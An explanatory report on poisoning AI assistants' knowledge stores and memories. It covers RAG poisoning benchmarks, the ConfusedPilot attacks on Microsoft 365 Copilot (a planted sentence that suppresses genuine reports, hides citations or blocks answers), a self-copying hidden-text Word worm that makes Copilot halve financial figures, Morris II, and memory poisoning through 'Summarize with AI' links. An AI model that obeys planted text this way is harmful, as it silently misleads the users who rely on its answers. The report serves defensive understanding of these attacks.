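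The table compares the three attacks. It includes reruns of earlier attacks that later researchers used as baselines. The PoisonedRAG rows are for the version that needs no access to the embedding model.

| Attack and tester | Planted passages per question | Genuine passages in the store | Models that wrote the answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88% to 99% |
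| PoisonedRAG, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Four GPT models | 52% to 83% |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Four GPT models | 84% to 98% |
| PoisonedRAG, Lu and colleagues | 1 | About 115 to 9,139 | Four small open models | 22% to 46% |
| CorruptRAG, Lu and colleagues | 1 | About 115 to 9,139 | Four small open models | 28% to 77% |
| ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues | 1 | About 115 to 9,139 | Four small open models | 61% to 91% |

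ToxicRAG matched or beat the other attacks in all twelve combinations of model and question set, but the document stores in these tests were tiny. Lu and colleagues kept only the genuine passages linked to the 100 chosen questions, then added 100 planted ones, which made up nearly half of the Natural Questions store. In the largest of these stores, with 9,139 genuine passages, a planted document reached the top five for only 66% of the questions, and the success rate fell to between 61% and 63%. Lu and colleagues also padded the HotpotQA store to as many as 100,000 passages, and ToxicRAG's success varied less across sizes than CorruptRAG's. They ran that test only once per size, and even the largest store was far smaller than the full collection.

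The comparison between attacks is also imprecise, because Lu and colleagues drew the questions separately for each attack and ran each test once. When they later repeated ToxicRAG on Natural Questions with the same stated settings, its success rate against one model was 71% instead of 88%. This gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over the next-best attack. The low figures for CorruptRAG don't refute the original ones, because the models, embedding model and scoring all differed, but they do show that a success rate on one system is a poor guide to the rate on another.

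In ToxicRAG's tests on Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 47% of questions with ToxicRAG and 85% with the basic version of CorruptRAG, yet ToxicRAG misled the models more often. Once a planted document is among the top results, its content may matter more than its exact rank.

### Genuine documents that oppose the false one

For some questions, a forged document competes with few genuine passages. Zhang and colleagues checked the top five results for 50 Natural Questions items in a document store that had not been tampered with, and most items had fewer than three relevant passages. A company's records may contain even fewer. A supplier's delivery terms, for example, might appear in a single contract, which leaves most of the places in the search results open to a forgery.

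To test the attacks against more correct evidence, Zhang and colleagues wrote five correct passages for every question, added them to the store and raised *k* to 10. The success rate of PoisonedRAG's single passage, which simply states the false answer, fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions and from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA. CorruptRAG's passage, which also explains away the correct answer, still succeeded for 72% to 81% of the questions across the three stores.

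This suggests that models can favor a passage that claims to be more recent over several others that agree with each other. The attack exploits this preference, which is often right for real business files, where the newest price list should override older ones. The experiment gave the models no reliable dates or authorship records, so they had little else to judge by. The GPT models are also old, and newer ones may handle such conflicts differently.

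### Questions the attacker does not foresee

The success rates in the table all assume that the attacker knows the question. But an attacker who expects staff to ask about the refund limit doesn't need to predict their exact wording. When Zhang and colleagues had a model paraphrase each question before the search, the success rate of CorruptRAG's basic version fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 92% to 74% on MS-MARCO.

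Passages planted for particular questions are less likely to be retrieved for other questions on the same topic, and much less likely when the document store is large. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this by building passages for one set of questions on a topic and then running 5,000 other questions on that topic. It measured how often at least one planted passage reached the top results, but did not check the final answers. PoisonedRAG's passages always reached the top results for the original questions. For the new ones, the rate was 90.8% in a store of 10,000 documents and 9.6% in a store of 100,000. Topic-FlipRAG, an attack designed to cover a whole topic, did better, but its rate still fell from 93.7% at 10,000 documents to 9.2% at 500,000.

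Size has this effect because each additional genuine document on the topic may outrank the forged one. In the earlier ranking example, the forged note came third with a similarity of 0.89. If the company adds a board paper that scores 0.93 and a press release that scores 0.91, the note drops to fifth and does not reach the model.

Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, cites a separate reproduction of this kind of attack, J. Lin's graduation project at Jinan University. It also found that success declined as the store grew, in this case from tens of documents to more than a thousand, though the thesis gives no rates. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded in stores of millions, probably because total size matters less than how many genuine passages are closer to the question than the planted one.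 Even among millions, few passages will be closer than one that copies a known question, but a looser match can be outranked in a store of a thousand. Lin's passages may have been looser matches, which could explain the different results.

Large search systems add another obstacle for attackers. The classic experiments compare the question with every document, which becomes slow as a store grows. Many commercial systems, including Azure AI Search and Elasticsearch, can use a faster method called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). It links each document to others with similar vectors, then starts at one point and follows the links towards better matches. The search visits only part of the store, so it can miss a planted document that would have ranked highly. In a store of 500,000 documents, Chen and colleagues measured an average search time of 0.7 milliseconds with HNSW and 70.5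 milliseconds with full comparison. HNSW lowered Topic-FlipRAG's retrieval rate for its original questions by 8.6 percentage points at that size, and by 17.4 points at a million documents. Both reductions are much smaller than the drop from asking new questions.

Document processing can also weaken an attack. Most experiments add short planted passages to the store unchanged, but a company's system splits longer files into chunks, which may separate the false claim from the text meant to get it retrieved. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks work only when a document escapes this processing, for instance because it is short, and that even slight rephrasing can halve their effect. It also describes training a model to write false text that still works after such changes, so attackers can plan for ordinary processing.

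None of this protects a small, specialised store very well. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) tested a collection of rules in which one planted rule made up 1.6% of the total, and the search retrieved that rule for about 85% of the prompts. A folder of expense rules or discount limits is more like this collection than like Wikipedia, and an employee can guess what colleagues will ask about it.

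### A test on building regulations

Yingyan He's own experiment, from late 2026, is closer to a working business tool. It used the UK government's guidance on building regulations, split into 850 chunks. The search system was LightRAG, an open-source tool that searches both the text and a network of facts extracted from it. Most of the 150 questions asked for specific values, such as the minimum width of a stair. The attack followed PoisonedRAG's method, planting up to five passages per question.

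The search retrieved planted text every time, even with one planted passage per question. But with five, the system gave the false value for only 33 of the 150 questions (22%). The other 78% of the attacks met the retrieval condition but failed the generation condition.

Two differences from the original PoisonedRAG test probably explain much of the gap. LightRAG gave the model up to 20 chunks, so five planted passages couldn't crowd out the genuine guidance. The scoring was also stricter, because an attack succeeded only if the answer contained the false value and left out the true one, while PoisonedRAG counted any answer that contained the false value. The model, a 2026 version of DeepSeek, was also newer, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the others.

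The strict scoring missed another kind of harm. In three further cases, the planted document was a fake amendment notice, and the system repeated the notice in all 18 answers. Many of these answers scored as correct because they contained the correct value, but they also said that the value was no longer in force, so a builder who followed them would use the wrong figure.

The tone of the answers also gave little warning. Poisoning the store lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points. An employee who checks only the answers that sound uncertain would miss most of the errors.

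### How far models follow false documents

Attack studies choose the passages most likely to mislead a model. Another way to measure the generation condition is to damage documents in a controlled way and count how many answers change. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, October 2026) did this with a benchmark of the same name.

They started with 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and turned each into a short reference article that contains the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

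- factual corruption, which replaces the correct option with a plausible wrong one
- contradiction, which keeps the correct option but adds a statement that another is right
- numeric typos, which add, drop or swap digits in the correct answer but keep its option letter
- off-topic filler, which adds two or three irrelevant sentences

Five models each answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, making 52,500 answers. In one condition the models had no documents, in another they had only clean ones, and in twelve they had only documents with one kind and severity of damage. In the last, the search could return any version of a document. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity.

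| Model | No documents | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typos | Off-topic filler | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
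| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

Every model scored at least 98.6% with clean documents, so a company that tested only with those would see almost no difference between the models. Under factual corruption, their scores differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about 75%, slightly below its score without documents. Qwen3-32B fell to about 30%, even though it had answered 83.1% of the questions correctly from its training alone. This means that on more than half of the questions, the false document kept Qwen from giving a correct answer that it could have given without it.

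Numeric typos and filler did less harm mainly because they left the correct answer in place. An article with a typo might give a dose of 10 milligrams instead of 100 but still identify option B as correct, and the model only had to choose a letter. The small drop therefore doesn't mean that a company can rely on a model to copy figures. In the sales report, the number itself is the answer, so a typo would make the answer wrong. Filler left the whole answer intact, and the models could still find it, scoring 94% or more.

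The kind of damage mattered more than its severity. Subtle and obvious factual corruption gave similar scores for every model. With contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% at the middle severity level and about 56% at the other two. But Claude 3 Haiku produced the levels from written instructions, and nobody checked whether people would rank them the same way, so this pattern may come from how it wrote the articles.

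### Why knowledge did not predict resistance

Without documents, Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, but with corrupted documents it scored about 45 points lower. Keeping to a known answer when a document disagrees is evidently different from knowing it, and Yang and colleagues treat it as a separate ability that depends on how a model weighs the document against its training. Their experiment measures the outcome but can't show what causes it, and five models are too few to establish a general rule.

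The results for contradictory articles, which contained both the correct and the false answer, support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 89.2% of the time, more often than it did with no document. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with these articles than with ones that lacked the correct answer, although it had answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 without a document.

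Even Claude Opus 4.6's resistance may not carry over to a company's own records. The exam questions are public, and the models may have seen many of them in training and so had prior knowledge to compare with a false article. No model has learned the fictional company's fourth-quarter sales in training, so if every retrieved document gives $5.1 million, the model has no memory of $4.2 million to check that figure against.

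Models seem able to make good use of genuine documents mixed in with damaged ones. In the mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged, yet the models scored between 74.7% and 95.0%, far above their results with factual corruption alone. The task was easier than the 79% suggests, however, because only three of the twelve damaged versions completely replaced the correct option. Six had only typos or filler and still supported it, and the other three contained it alongside a wrong one.

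Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower with the mixed store (82.4%) than with no documents (86.7%). A neglected knowledge base can make a capable model less accurate than it would be without one, at least on questions it can already answer.

The RAGStress corruptions imitate natural errors, such as data-entry mistakes, outdated entries and sources that disagree, and Yang and colleagues don't offer the scores as estimates of what an attacker would achieve. An attacker could do better by writing a passage that dismisses the genuine ones, as CorruptRAG does. But the harshest conditions removed every uncorrupted version of the article, which an attacker who can only add documents can't do.

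The multiple-choice format also limits the results. It makes scoring reliable, but these models had to pick a letter, whereas a model that writes a free answer can mention a conflict between sources or decline to choose. The prompt did not warn the models that documents might be wrong. A Claude model wrote all the corruptions, and two of the five tested models are Claude models, which could have affected the comparison in either direction.

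### Public pages written to sway assistants

When an assistant searches the web, anyone can add to the sources it draws on. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker can host a website, post fake news or edit Wikipedia. They cite an estimate that malicious edits could reach at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The aim may be commercial, such as making an assistant recommend one brand whenever someone asks for advice. Chen and colleagues designed an attack that does this without knowing the exact questions people will ask. Some planted documents cover different kinds of question a buyer might ask, and others connect those topics so that a search that finds one document is likely to find more. All of them credit the same product with the same benefit. In a store of two million Wikipedia documents, the search retrieved planted text for over 72% of new questions on the topic, and the attack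 succeeded for up to 31%. That test used a private copy of Wikipedia and ranked documents only by their similarity to the question. A public search engine also weighs signals such as a site's reputation, which would make a new page harder to promote. But the owner of a public page can question the same assistant that customers use, check whether the page appears in the answer, and rewrite it until it does.

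## Suppressed sources and altered documents that spread through an office

An employee can test and rewrite a false document much as the owner of a public page can, and there are usually fewer competing sources. Anyone who can save a file in a shared folder can ask the company's assistant a question a few minutes later and see whether its answer has changed.

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ConfusedPilot*, whose name combines "Copilot" with Hardy's term "confused deputy". Their attacker is an employee who can add a document that colleagues and Copilot can read. The attacker doesn't alter the model or the victim's question, and needs no access to the victim's other files. Copilot has changed a great deal since 2024, so the results describe how one early version behaved.

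### Two reports on the same quarter

In the example, a fictional company sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes the genuine fourth-quarter report. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants to damage the company's business in the region, so she writes a false report in the same format and shares it. Bob, the executive sales director, has to decide what to do with the region and asks Copilot about jacket sales.

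| | Alice's genuine report | Eve's false report | Figures Copilot gave from Eve's report, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $11.1 million, up 65% | $1.1 million, down 65% | $11.1 million, down 65% |
| West | $14.1 million, up 25% | $4.1 million, down 25% | $14.1 million, down 25% |
| South | $25.3 million, up 35% | $5.3 million, down 35% | $25.3 million, down 35% |
| Plan for the region | Expand | Close | Close |

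Eve's first attempt failed because Copilot gave Bob both accounts, one after the other, with a link to each file. RoyChowdhury and colleagues reason that Bob would suspect one of the reports and that Eve, whose name was on the false one, would have to explain it. Anyone who read the whole answer could see the conflict, even though Copilot hadn't detected the forgery.

Oddly, every printed answer in the table's last column that draws on Eve's report combines Alice's dollar amounts with Eve's direction of change. The links in the failed attempt are also reversed, with Eve's account linked to Alice's file. RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't comment on this. Copilot may have blended the two reports, which would be hard to catch because Bob could check all three amounts against Alice's report and find them correct. Or the researchers may have made a mistake when writing up the example, in which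 case the printed answers aren't exact transcripts. The examples are better evidence that Copilot's conclusion changed than of the exact figures it gave.

### One added line

Eve then added a sentence to her report claiming that it took precedence over every other document on the subject. This time Copilot gave Bob only the false account and didn't mention Alice's report. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the file.

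Nobody had altered Alice's report, and Bob still had permission to open it. According to the researchers, the search retrieved it and passed it to the model along with Eve's. The model left Alice's report out when it wrote the answer, so a company that checked her file for changes or reviewed its permissions would have found nothing wrong.

Gibney's hidden email notice and the CorruptRAG passages also worked by dismissing the competing text. Eve's version takes less preparation than PoisonedRAG, which needs a language model to write a passage for each question. Eve needs only one stock sentence, which applies to whatever Bob asks on the topic. RoyChowdhury and colleagues list three wordings they tried, some of which present the text as authoritative and one as the most recent information.

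Copilot's answer still linked to Eve's file, so Bob could see who had written it. Eve then added text to the file asking Copilot not to cite it, and gave privacy as the reason. Copilot repeated the false account without a link. Bob could then either trust an answer he couldn't quickly check or discard it and get no use from Copilot. RoyChowdhury and colleagues worry that readers may assume an answer without a source comes from Copilot's general knowledge, but a reader who expects a link under every answer might find its absence suspicious.

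A third addition marked the content as confidential. Copilot then told Bob that security policy prevented it from answering, and it withheld Alice's information along with Eve's. This attack on availability uses a safeguard against the company, because Copilot treated a label as policy even though any employee could type it. It is also the least deceptive of the three, since Bob knows that he has received no answer and can look for the report himself.

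### The delay before an answer changes

None of these additions worked immediately. Copilot searches an index of the company's files because checking every file for every question would be slow and expensive. The system refreshes this index at intervals, so it can lack a new file or still contain a deleted one until the next refresh.

To measure the delay, RoyChowdhury and colleagues filled SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents, with files made from the HotpotQA collection. They added the planted files and repeated one question until the answer changed.

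| Effect of the planted files | 100 genuine, 1 planted | 500 genuine, 5 planted | 500 genuine, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the genuine documents | 74 seconds | 336 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Remove the citation | 213 seconds | 623 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Block the answer | 284 seconds | 672 seconds | 712 seconds |
| Remove the citation, with suppression already working | 38 seconds | 87 seconds | 107 seconds |
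| Block the answer, with suppression already working | 57 seconds | 104 seconds | 138 seconds |

The longest delay was just under 12 minutes. Planting more files made the attacker wait longer, probably because Copilot had more to index. The wait also grew when the attacker could access only half of the 500 genuine documents, with suppression using five planted files taking 587 seconds instead of 336. RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't explain why the attacker's permissions would affect the answer someone else receives, and the reason isn't obvious.

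These figures measure only how quickly a change took effect. The paper gives no success rates to compare with those for PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG.

### Answers from a deleted file

Copilot also lagged when content was removed. After Eve deleted her report, Copilot kept giving its false figures for about 42 seconds. Its answers still included what looked like a proper citation, but the link led to an error page, so Bob could not read the document. When Eve kept the file and deleted only the false text, the figures lasted for about 74 seconds.

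Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* warned that corrupted information may linger after someone removes the malicious document. In these tests, it lingered for little more than a minute. Eve could hardly rely on Bob asking his question in the 42 seconds after she deleted the file. If a company refreshes its own index overnight, the corrupted information could linger for hours.

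Because Copilot can keep using a document briefly after it is deleted, someone who removes a forged report and tests Copilot straight away could get the false answer again and start looking for a second forgery that doesn't exist. Copilot could also still reveal the contents of a genuine document for 164 seconds after the researchers deleted it, long enough to expose a confidential file that its owner had shared by mistake.

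### When a false answer becomes a document

Eve's false report can keep misleading people after she deletes it, in what RoyChowdhury and colleagues call a cascading attack. While the report is in the index, Bob asks Copilot about jacket sales, puts the answer into a planning memo, and saves the memo where colleagues can read it. Eve then deletes her report, and the index soon drops it. When a colleague later asks about the region, Copilot can retrieve Bob's memo and repeat the false account.

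The claim began in a saleswoman's file, but it now has more authority because it comes from the executive sales director, who believes it. If Copilot cites the memo, the citation is accurate and leads an investigator to Bob.

Only part of this sequence has experimental support. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say they combined two attacks, and they give suppression followed by deletion as an example. They don't report a complete cycle in which one person saved a false answer and Copilot then used it to mislead someone else. In their timing tests, Copilot couldn't create a new document from a file that had already been deleted, so Bob has to create the memo with Copilot before Eve deletes her report. If Eve removed only the false text and kept the file, Copilot could still write that text into new documents for about 39 seconds.

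The paper doesn't discuss another obstacle. Bob's memo would contain Eve's false figures but probably not her added sentence, because Copilot followed that sentence without repeating it in the answer. Without it, nothing would suppress Alice's report. When the colleague asks a question, Copilot might retrieve both the report and the memo and show the conflict, as it did in Eve's failed attempt.

The cascade therefore works best when Alice's report no longer ranks among the top results, or when several people have saved the false answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding five correct passages sharply reduced the effect of a passage that simply stated a falsehood. Five memos repeating Eve's figures might likewise reduce the effect of one genuine report, although none of these studies tested that.

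### A Word document that copies its own instructions

Two years later, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, removed that obstacle by making the instructions travel with the false figures. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter a report and then copy the instructions into it. The new report could affect the next one in the same way.

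The attacker hides the instructions in an ordinary document, in white text on a white background. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* gives the text size as eight points. As with the hidden email text, the model can still read instructions that the reader can't see. The attacker then shares the file and needs no access to the victim's Microsoft account.

An employee can trigger the attack by attaching the poisoned document as source material for a new draft. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reported that Copilot can also find the document by itself while searching the victim's OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, for relevant material.

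According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the hidden text contained two instructions. The first was to halve every financial figure in a new quarterly report. The second was to add the hidden text to that report, again in white, and was worded as a routine way to track sources and keep the page readable. Copilot followed both without telling the user. When someone used the report as source material, the instructions could take effect again, even if the original file no longer existed.

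Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee uses it to help draft a financial report, and Copilot alters the company's own figures, which can happen even if the analysis never mentions the company. Li's hidden certification claim could add a falsehood to a summary, but a claim alone can't change numbers that come from another source.

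Halving every figure is also harder to notice than it sounds, because the parts still add up to the totals and percentage changes stay the same. If a draft halved the fictional company's fourth-quarter sales from $4.2 million to $2.1 million, and halved the previous year's sales too, the fall would still be 6%. Checking a total against its items, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in one of Li's tests, would not reveal the error. A reader would have to know roughly how much the company sells or compare the report with the accounts. A second halving would give $1.05 million, which more people would question.

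Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI security, wrote that job applicants were already using hidden white text, but that this was the first case he had seen in which the text was designed to copy itself. Smith, who writes for the security company Gridinsoft, points out in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that nobody had shown the attack starting when a person merely received, previewed or opened the file. The document contains no malicious program, and the text does nothing until an AI system processes it. Smith also found no public evidence that anyone had used the method against a real organisation.

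### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft the exact wording he used, along with videos and steps for reproducing the attack. They had agreed to coordinate for 90 days before publication, and they extended the period twice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft released a first mitigation, a new editing tool called Edit with Copilot |
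| 9 April | Måløy found that the tool blocked the original wording, then reproduced the attack with new instructions to alter financial figures |
| 14 July | Microsoft released a second mitigation, which moved Copilot in Word to the GPT-5.5 model |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published the findings but withheld the exact wording |

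At publication, Måløy wrote that the attack still worked with every current mitigation in place, and that no robust mitigation existed for the broader class of attack. He published anyway because companies couldn't take precautions against a risk they didn't know about.

His disclosure shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is, because he doesn't say how many attempts his successful reproductions took. The attack also worked on GPT-5.6, so moving to a newer model wasn't enough to stop it, although the same wording might have worked less often than before. Similarly, Smith says the first fix stopped the original wording, which made the attack harder but didn't end it.

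Måløy argues that the failures occur because a model has to read a document to judge whether it is malicious, and by then the document is already affecting the judgement. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A second model that screens documents for the first would have the same weakness. His argument is a good reason not to expect certainty from any model that acts as its own guard, but it doesn't show that detection must often fail. It also doesn't apply to simple rules. Software can remove white text on a white background without judging what the text means, although attackers can hide text in many other places.

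### Microsoft's response

In a statement to The Register that TechRadar reprinted, Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings" and that its safeguards block malicious instructions at several points. It asked customers to install updates, be careful with content from unknown sources and review AI-written material before using it. The statement did not include a date for a complete fix.

This seems to contradict Måløy, who could still reproduce the attack on the day he published. Both accounts could be accurate if Microsoft meant the specific prompts he had reported and he meant the general method. The general method is what matters to a company that uses Copilot, because an attacker can choose new wording. Nakibly (2025), writing for Microsoft the previous October, had said that Copilot ignores malicious instructions in source material once it detects them, but it evidently did not detect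 Måløy's reworded instructions.

Microsoft's other new protections from that summer deal with email. Microsoft (2026) announced that from early July its Defender product would look for planted instructions in messages and quarantine the clearest cases. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a setting that stops Copilot from using any email from outside the company in its answers. Microsoft released it as a public preview in July and planned general release for late January 2027. The setting also applies to messages that arrived before an administrator turned it on, so the same question can get a different answer afterward. Companies that depend on information from customers and suppliers may find it too strict, and Office 365 IT Pros suggests limiting it to likely targets such as executives.

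Neither measure would have stopped the attack in Måløy's example, because the employee downloads the market analysis from a website. A rule based on where a file came from also stops working after the first copy, because the second file to carry the attack is an internal report that a colleague wrote on the company's own system.

Måløy had also found that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook show the wrong meeting times in a daily summary, or report a cyberattack that wasn't happening. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but iTnews reported that the fix works only if a company has turned on Outlook's label for external senders. The fix appears to rely on identifying messages from outside the company, and an infected report from a colleague would not carry that label.

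### Morris II, the earlier email example

Måløy credits Morris II, a 2024 experiment, with showing earlier that instructions could copy themselves between AI email assistants that used RAG to draft messages from stored mail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three parts of the planted text. The first was meant to take priority over the assistant's other instructions, the second told the assistant to reproduce the text in its reply, and the third did the harm, in this case by adding sensitive details from the victim's mail. The recipient's assistant stored the reply, and a later search could retrieve it and start the process again.

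The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. An updated version of the study also followed the text through 20 successive hops. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text still copied itself and caused harm almost every time, while the success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests took place in a controlled setting, and nobody observed such a worm in public email.

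*AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris II for using simplified assistants and describes earlier attacks of this kind as limited to a single hop, which is hard to reconcile with the 20-hop test. In its own 2,250 trials, run with five different models on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, the attack copied itself from one agent to another. Those agents act without waiting for a person to start each task, whereas an infected report in Word can spread further only when someone uses Copilot to draft or edit.

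### Three ways for an alteration to spread

A false sales figure can move through an office by three different routes, and one document can use all of them.

| What spreads | What it needs for each further step | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| False content that people reuse | Someone who believes the figure and copies it into a slide, email or decision | Someone checks it against the original record |
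| False content that the system retrieves again | A saved copy in the index, a later question that brings it up, and a model that prefers it to any genuine source | Someone corrects or deletes every copy, and the index refreshes |
| Instructions that copy themselves | An assistant that reads the instructions, follows them and writes them into a new file, which someone then uses in another AI task | A model ignores them, or a person or program removes them from the file |

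After the AI gives the first false answer, people can spread it without using AI again. If Bob reads Eve's figures aloud in a meeting, turning Copilot off won't help. This route is also the hardest to measure, and these experiments didn't try to, since Alice, Bob and Eve are fictional and no real managers made decisions based on the answers.

Whether an AI system retrieves a false document repeatedly depends on how the search ranks it and on what else the company has stored. A false memo can sit in a folder for months without effect, then supply the answer to the first question that matches it. The company's files gain another copy of the false information only if someone saves that answer.

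Self-copying instructions are the hardest to spread, because the assistant has to follow them at every step. Their spread depends on *n*, the number of later AI drafts that use an infected file, and *p*, the share of those drafts into which the assistant copies the instructions. Each infected file produces *n* × *p* new ones on average. The number of infected files tends to grow if this figure is above 1, and the chain tends to die out if it is below 1. At the Morris II copying rate of about one in five, an assistant would have to write more than five messages for the number to grow, each to an assistant the instructions had not yet reached. If only two colleagues reuse a quarterly report with Copilot, the copying would have to succeed more than half the time.

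Måløy gives no value for *p*, and *n* varies by office. A template or a standard market analysis might go into dozens of drafts, while most reports probably go into none. The number is likely to rise as more people draft with AI. The Next Web reported that Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in July.

A chain that dies out can still leave damage behind. Suppose Copilot halves the figures in a report but fails to copy the instructions into it. The report can't infect other documents, and a scan for hidden text finds nothing, but colleagues can still quote the false figures and Copilot can still retrieve them. Blocking the instructions in a later version of Copilot wouldn't correct the figures. Somebody would have to find the affected reports. To make this possible, Måløy suggests that AI-written documents carry a record of their sources and the model's edits.

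## False preferences and facts stored in an assistant's memory

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or preferences in the notes an assistant keeps about its user so that they influence later conversations. A false claim can remain in those notes even if a company corrects every altered report.

### What an assistant saves and when it reads it back

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The software around it creates a memory by saving short statements, such as "works in finance" or "prefers tables", and adding them to later prompts. Users can ask it to save something, but it also saves statements on its own. Microsoft says Copilot infers details such as a user's job role and common tasks from their chats. According to *PersistBench* (2026), which tests when models should disregard old memories, ChatGPT can extract memories at every turn of a conversation,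 while Claude does so at the end of a session.

Other people's words can also enter an assistant's memory. itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* reproduces a Microsoft notice about a feature that summarises emails, chats and meeting transcripts into Copilot's memory. Microsoft expects to finish releasing it at the end of December 2026. A supplier's email could then shape what Copilot remembers about a manager, even if the manager never asked Copilot to read it.

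When the user starts a new conversation, the simplest design puts the whole memory in front of the request. *PersistBench* writes this as *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where *M* is the full set of memories, *q* is the user's question and ‖ means joining the two texts. Many products work this way, so one bad entry can affect unrelated requests. The entry reaches the model whether the user asks about cloud suppliers or a retirement speech, while a forged report in a knowledge base reaches it only if the report matches the question. Other systems search the memory and add only the entries that seem relevant.

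The hidden notice in Gibney's test email changed only summaries of that email, so deleting the email would have ended the attack. A planted memory can remain after its source is deleted. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for memory poisoning, describes memory updates as *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ). The memory after session *t* is the previous memory, updated (*U*) with the record of that session (*τ*ₜ). An entry planted in session 5 therefore remains in session 50 unless an update in between removes it.

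### Memory requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using assistants' memories to advertise. Its security researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. Most major assistants accept links that contain a prewritten prompt. Websites use such links for "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page.

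In some of the prompts, the company asked the assistant for a summary and also told it to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the one to use for a whole subject, such as finance or event planning. Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive prompts, companies tried to store an entire sales pitch, including product features, in the assistant's memory.

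Setting this up takes little skill. Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools, including CiteMET, a free code package for adding the buttons to a website. Promoters of these tools call them an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting pages to rank higher in search results.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether anyone received a different recommendation. It says that success varied by assistant and changed over time as protections improved, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. The number of companies is probably an undercount, because buttons that exist only on websites don't appear in email traffic.

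Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional site called ProductivityHub. According to The Decoder, the assistant recorded under "Interests" that the user had summarised an article and preferred ProductivityHub.com as a source of productivity advice. The user had never expressed this preference, which came from the company behind the site.

The method also avoids the common defence of treating web pages and emails as untrusted, because the prompt arrives in the box where the user normally types. Microsoft says in one passage that the prompts run automatically and in another that they fill the input field. If an assistant waits for the user to press Enter, a careful user can read the extra request first.

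### A hypothetical purchase

Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief and an invented cloud provider, Relecloud. The details below extend that hypothetical case.

The finance chief reads a blog post about cloud costs and clicks the summary button. The assistant gives an accurate summary and saves a note that Relecloud is the best provider for large companies. Five weeks later, the finance chief uploads proposals from three providers and asks for a comparison. The software adds the saved note to the prompt, so the model receives three genuine proposals and what looks like the user's preference.

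The comparison puts Relecloud first. It opens with Relecloud's reliability record and leaves its high early termination fee to the last line. Every figure matches the proposals, so a colleague who checks them finds no mistake, and the company signs a contract for several years.

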